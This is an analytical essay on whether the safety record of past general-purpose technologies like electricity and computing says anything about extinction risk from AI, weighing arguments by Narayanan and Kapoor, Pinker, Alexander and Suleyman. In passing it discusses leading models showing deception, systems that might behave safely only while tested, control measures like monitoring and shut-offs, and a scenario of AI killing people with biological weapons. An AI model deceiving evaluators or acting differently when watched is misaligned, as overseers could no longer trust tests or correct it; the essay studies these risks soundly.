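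The order in which technologies are drawn can make future draws safer or more dangerous than past ones. If protective technologies come first, they can make a later invention less harmful, which is why Bostrom recommends speeding up their development. But people started with farming and bronze, which gave no individual or small group the power to destroy a civilization. If all the black balls lie deeper in the tube, the first 24 draws would have included none of them, however many there are, so those draws give no information about the rest under any theory of self-locating evidence.

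## Judging arguments that cite the safety of electricity and computing

People who expect AI to turn out well often compare it with electricity and computing, which changed the world without coming close to ending it. Some treat the safety of those technologies as statistical evidence that the next one will probably be safe too. Others argue that the ways people kept those technologies safe will also work for AI. The strength of the first argument depends on how many cases there are and how similar they are. The second depends on whether those methods kept the earlier technologies safe and whether they would work for AI. The best-known recent writers who are optimistic about AI mostly make the second argument.

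### Two technologies as evidence

If two technologies have not caused extinction, the 95% upper bound on the extinction rate per technology is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%. Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance that a third technology will cause extinction, which is as high as many pessimists' estimates for AI.

Other ways of counting help very little. Electricity and computing together have been in wide use for roughly 200 technology-years. If the hazard is constant, that gives an upper bound of 1.5% a year, or 53% over 50 years. The two technologies also aren't independent, because computers run on electricity. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they count as only 1.3 trials, and the bound per technology rises to 89%.

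An author who names only electricity and computing has also chosen them after seeing how they turned out. The full list of 24 avoids that problem and provides much more evidence, so anyone arguing from a count should use it. Anyone who discusses electricity alone needs to explain what kept it safe.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity in the second sentence of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), so it is easy to mistake their essay for a counting argument. In fact they repeat their 2024 view that AI risk has no useful reference class, and they give no probability of catastrophe. They use the history of electricity as evidence about how fast technologies spread. Their case can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

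1. AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, not when developers build it.
2. Where mistakes are costly, people adopt new technology slowly, over decades.
3. Organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones.
4. Engineers can control very capable systems with tools such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.
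5. People can therefore stay in control of AI without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. Slow adoption mainly supports their forecast that the economy will change gradually. Their safety argument is mostly about control, which they think "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A reader can accept the economic forecast and still doubt that AI is safe.

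The premise of slow adoption has good historical support, but people disagree about whether AI fits the pattern. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a medical association's survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The figures probably differ so much because the surveys counted different uses.

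Average adoption is a poor guide to extinction risk. AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A hospital that waits 20 years to adopt AI does not slow a company that immediately uses its newest model for its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their evidence applies much better to hospitals and courts than to armies.

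To support the premise about testing, they imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down long before anyone gave a similar system real power. They also cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media companies faced much weaker pressure, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. AI Futures Project adds a case of carelessness, in which a social network released an untested update and its chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company soon withdrew the chatbot, then restored it.

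Testing works only if a system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem and note that developers can detect deception by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. They may be right, but the history of electricity can't show that, because engineers never had to worry that a generator would run safely only when it was being inspected.

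The history of particular industries is better evidence on whether competition makes companies careless than the list of 24 general-purpose technologies. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines all went through periods in which competitors cut corners on safety, until regulation made companies bear the costs. However, accidents in these industries left plenty of people alive to investigate and write new rules, so the same process can't protect anyone from a first accident that kills everybody.

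Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The label is useful for deciding what to study, but it doesn't make the risk smaller in the meantime. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a 50% chance of extinction if it is, still has to plan for a 5% risk of extinction.

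In a footnote to their guide, they also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have since made measuring progress towards self-improvement the first item on a new organisation's research agenda. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects. For protection, they rely on many defences at once and want resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks, to become central. Better evidence about self-improvement or those defences would affect their case far more than adding another safe technology to the list.

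### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

Pinker had appealed to the history of technology before. *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, a 2023 post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his complaint that discussions of the threat were "unmoored" from that history and from several other fields. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that engineers develop AI step by step and test it before use, as they do with other technologies. This argument, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, describes a mechanism, and the same doubts about testing apply.

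In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied in October to four arguments from Pinker's letter. The first does not depend on past technologies. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

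Alexander answers that his case needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of AI models is more intelligent than the last and that they will at some point overtake people. He cites studies finding that animals good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and says the same is true of AI models. He also says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better, and that later models then did what earlier ones could not. He contrasts GPT-3, which had trouble adding one trophy to two, with an internal OpenAI model that he says had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

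This is also a base-rate argument, but about forecasts. After three failures in three attempts, Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance that the next such forecast will fail too. That figure is rough, because one person made all three forecasts, and they were about closely related models. But the models' progress is itself strong evidence, and Alexander is right that nobody has a good reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability.

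Pinker's point about experiments still holds after this reply, because even a brilliant system may have to wait for laboratory results. The point shows that AI won't be all-knowing, but an AI wouldn't need to know everything to be able to kill everyone. Alexander needs further premises to conclude that progress will lead to extinction, because an AI more capable than people wouldn't necessarily harm them.

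Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write. In the passage, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away and was the year the authors had considered most likely. But the passage sets the killing in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. If powerful AI fails to appear on schedule, that will be evidence against the scenario's timing but little evidence about how dangerous such an AI would be.

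### Suleyman's case for containment

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman uses the list of 24 to warn that general-purpose technologies almost always get cheaper and spread everywhere, and that their inventors quickly lose control over what other people do with them. Attempts to stop them, such as the Ottoman resistance to printing, have mostly failed, though he treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception. He expects AI and synthetic biology to spread the same way. Because he considers them powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, he concludes that governments and companies must find a way to contain them despite the past failures.

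Lipsey and colleagues' list of general-purpose technologies is not evidence that containment usually fails. A technology has to become pervasive to be on the list, so all 24 entries have spread. Laplace's rule would give a 96% chance that the next entry will spread too, but that figure only reflects how the entries were chosen. The list leaves out chlorofluorocarbons, which governments did manage to restrict. To find out how often containment works, a researcher would need a list of technologies that people had tried to contain, compiled without regard to whether the attempts succeeded.

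Suleyman may still be right about AI. Software is easy to copy, and companies and countries are competing to build AI, so there is good reason to expect containment to be difficult. His claim that AI could be catastrophic also has to rest on evidence about AI, because the 24 entries include no extinctions.

### Current estimates against 0 in 24

According to Pinker, Alexander has given estimates between one in five and one in three for human extinction from AI. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the risk of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial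 intelligence at 10%* that among 1,321 of them, the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

We can use the record to test whether each figure could be the risk from a typical technology. If the typical risk were 25%, we would see a record with no catastrophes only 0.1% of the time, so someone who puts the risk from AI that high must believe that AI is not a typical technology on the list.

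We can also ask how confident that person has to be that AI is unusually dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical technology has a 1% chance of causing extinction, but a few dangerous ones each have a 50% chance. To reach a total of 25%, the person has to think there is a 49% chance that AI is one of the dangerous few, since 0.49 × 50% + 0.51 × 1% is about 25%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other estimates.

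| Estimate | Risk from AI | Chance of 0 in 24 if every technology were this risky | Chance that AI is one of the dangerous few |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, median | 5% | 29% | 8% |
| Hubinger | over 10% | under 8% | over 18% |
| AI Impacts 2023, mean | 16.2% | 1.4% | 31% |
| Alexander, lower figure | 20% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Alexander, higher figure | 33% | 0.006% | 66% |

The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, but the same record applies to all of them. None of the 24 technologies has permanently disempowered humanity as a whole, and all have existed for longer than the ten years Hubinger's estimate covers.

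A researcher who answers 5% can treat AI as an ordinary technology without contradicting the record. Hubinger's figure is close to the borderline, and both of Alexander's are well beyond it. Alexander doesn't treat AI as ordinary, though, as the title of his group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor makes clear. The record therefore doesn't contradict him, but it means his case depends on showing how AI differs from ordinary technologies.

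The test is less strict if the technologies are not independent. Grouping the 24 entries by era, with a correlation of 0.5, makes them equivalent to about eight independent trials. A 25% risk per technology would then produce no catastrophes about 10% of the time, so the usual 95% test would no longer reject it. An author who thinks the entries provide little independent evidence can't also use them to refute high estimates.

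Low estimates require confidence as well. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 0.1% but accepts that a dangerous technology would have a 50% chance of causing extinction. Even if typical technologies carry no risk, this person can give AI no more than a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. Under the same assumptions, LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% implies a chance of less than 0.02%. A record of 24 harmless technologies can't justify that much confidence, so the confidence has to come from knowledge of how AI works.

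The surveys also need some care, because people tend to answer questions about the chance of an AI catastrophe with round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half of whom gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or a similar disempowerment. That suggests the median had at least doubled in a year, but opinion may have changed much less.

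Kauk asked 241 AI language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do, but they aren't independent, because the models were trained on much the same text, which includes published surveys of experts. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating that text.

### Reasons to treat AI as typical or exceptional

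One reason to treat AI as typical is that we know almost nothing about future systems, and in that situation a broad class with many members is a safer guide than a narrow one with few. An author can easily choose a narrow class to fit a conclusion. People have also often feared inventions that turned out well, and Mueller's failed prophecies are a reason to ask for strong evidence before making an exception for AI. A further reason is that the mechanisms Narayanan and Kapoor describe (liability, regulation and commercial pressure) already apply to many uses of AI.

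Critics reply that "technology" is too broad a category to predict anything. Ploughs, hair clips and computer viruses are all technologies, but they share almost nothing that is relevant to whether they are dangerous. Enthusiasts often treat weapons as a separate category, which makes the rest look safer. The critics are right that the label "technology" alone is not evidence of how dangerous AI is, but the same is true of "weapon" and "alien mind", the labels some of them prefer.

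A single feature of AI can be stronger evidence about its risk than the whole list of past technologies. In the earlier example, 4% of technologies have a 50% chance of causing extinction and the rest have none, so a technology we know nothing about has a 2% chance of causing extinction. Suppose AI has a feature that is ten times as common among the dangerous technologies as among the harmless ones. The odds that AI is dangerous then rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of about 29%, and the risk of extinction rises to about 15%. This increase depends on the feature really being ten times as common among the dangerous technologies.

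We can't estimate that ratio from the list, because it contains no extinctions to compare with the harmless cases. Steinhardt advises looking instead for features that a technology shares with past causes of catastrophe, such as self-replication and coordination, which he thinks AI could have. Electricity has neither. Computing comes closer, since some malicious programs copy themselves. These two features are a specific reason to consider AI more dangerous than electricity.

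*Precedents for the Unprecedented* takes a similar approach to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), collecting cases from many fields in which a similar pattern has already done serious harm. This has the opposite fault to a list of successful technologies, because it leaves out cases in which the pattern appeared and nothing bad happened. We need both kinds of cases to know how dangerous the pattern is.

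The same method can identify features that made earlier technologies safe. An electrical fault usually hurts people nearby and is noticed at once, so engineers could learn from each fire and improve the wiring. An AI system would share that advantage if it failed in one place, visibly and slowly enough for people to correct it, but not if the same flaw sat unnoticed in millions of copies.

Speed is another possible difference. AI Futures Project expects AI to take over much of the work of AI research within two to ten years and then to improve itself very rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The reply is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may have come from past AI systems learning inefficiently. If so, the decades electricity took to spread are a poor guide to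 how quickly a system that learns faster will spread.

Earlier technologies had no goals, whereas Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect superintelligent AI to pursue the wrong ones.

Some reassuring arguments also treat AI as exceptional. Franzen believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did not, people could use other AI systems to fight back. No earlier technology provides evidence for either claim, so anyone who relies on them is no longer arguing from the record, and neither are Bensinger and colleagues.

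On balance, AI's capacity to be copied, its speed and its possible role in its own development are good enough reasons not to treat it as a random draw from the list of general-purpose technologies. They don't show that the risk is 25%, or any other particular number. The typical rate works best as a starting point, and an author whose estimate is much higher or lower should say which features justify the difference.

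### A checklist for claims that cite the record

1. Decide whether the author is counting safe technologies or explaining why they were safe. If it is an explanation, check whether the mechanism exists and whether it applies to AI. The remaining questions are mainly for counts.
2. Find the full list, and find out who compiled it and why. Two or three familiar examples are not a list.
3. Check that the evidence and the conclusion concern the same outcome over the same period. A record without extinctions says little about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity.
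4. Apply one attribution rule to every entry. An author who blames governments for the bombing of cities can't credit aircraft with the years of peace.
5. Ask what counts as one trial and how the hazard changes over time. A very low yearly rate may come mostly from thousands of years of farming and metalworking.
6. Reduce the number of trials to allow for dependence, and see whether the conclusion survives several plausible values.
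7. Find out whether the headline figure is an upper bound or an estimate. If it is an estimate, ask for the prior and how many imagined trials it is worth.
8. Look for unfinished cases. Nanotechnology is too young to count as safe, and nuclear weapons could still cause a catastrophe.
9. Ask what makes AI similar to the other entries, and whether that similarity has anything to do with why they were safe.
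10. Try the same argument on a case whose outcome is known. In early 1945, no weapon in history had destroyed a city in a single blow.
11. Ask what evidence about AI would change the author's estimate, and by how much.
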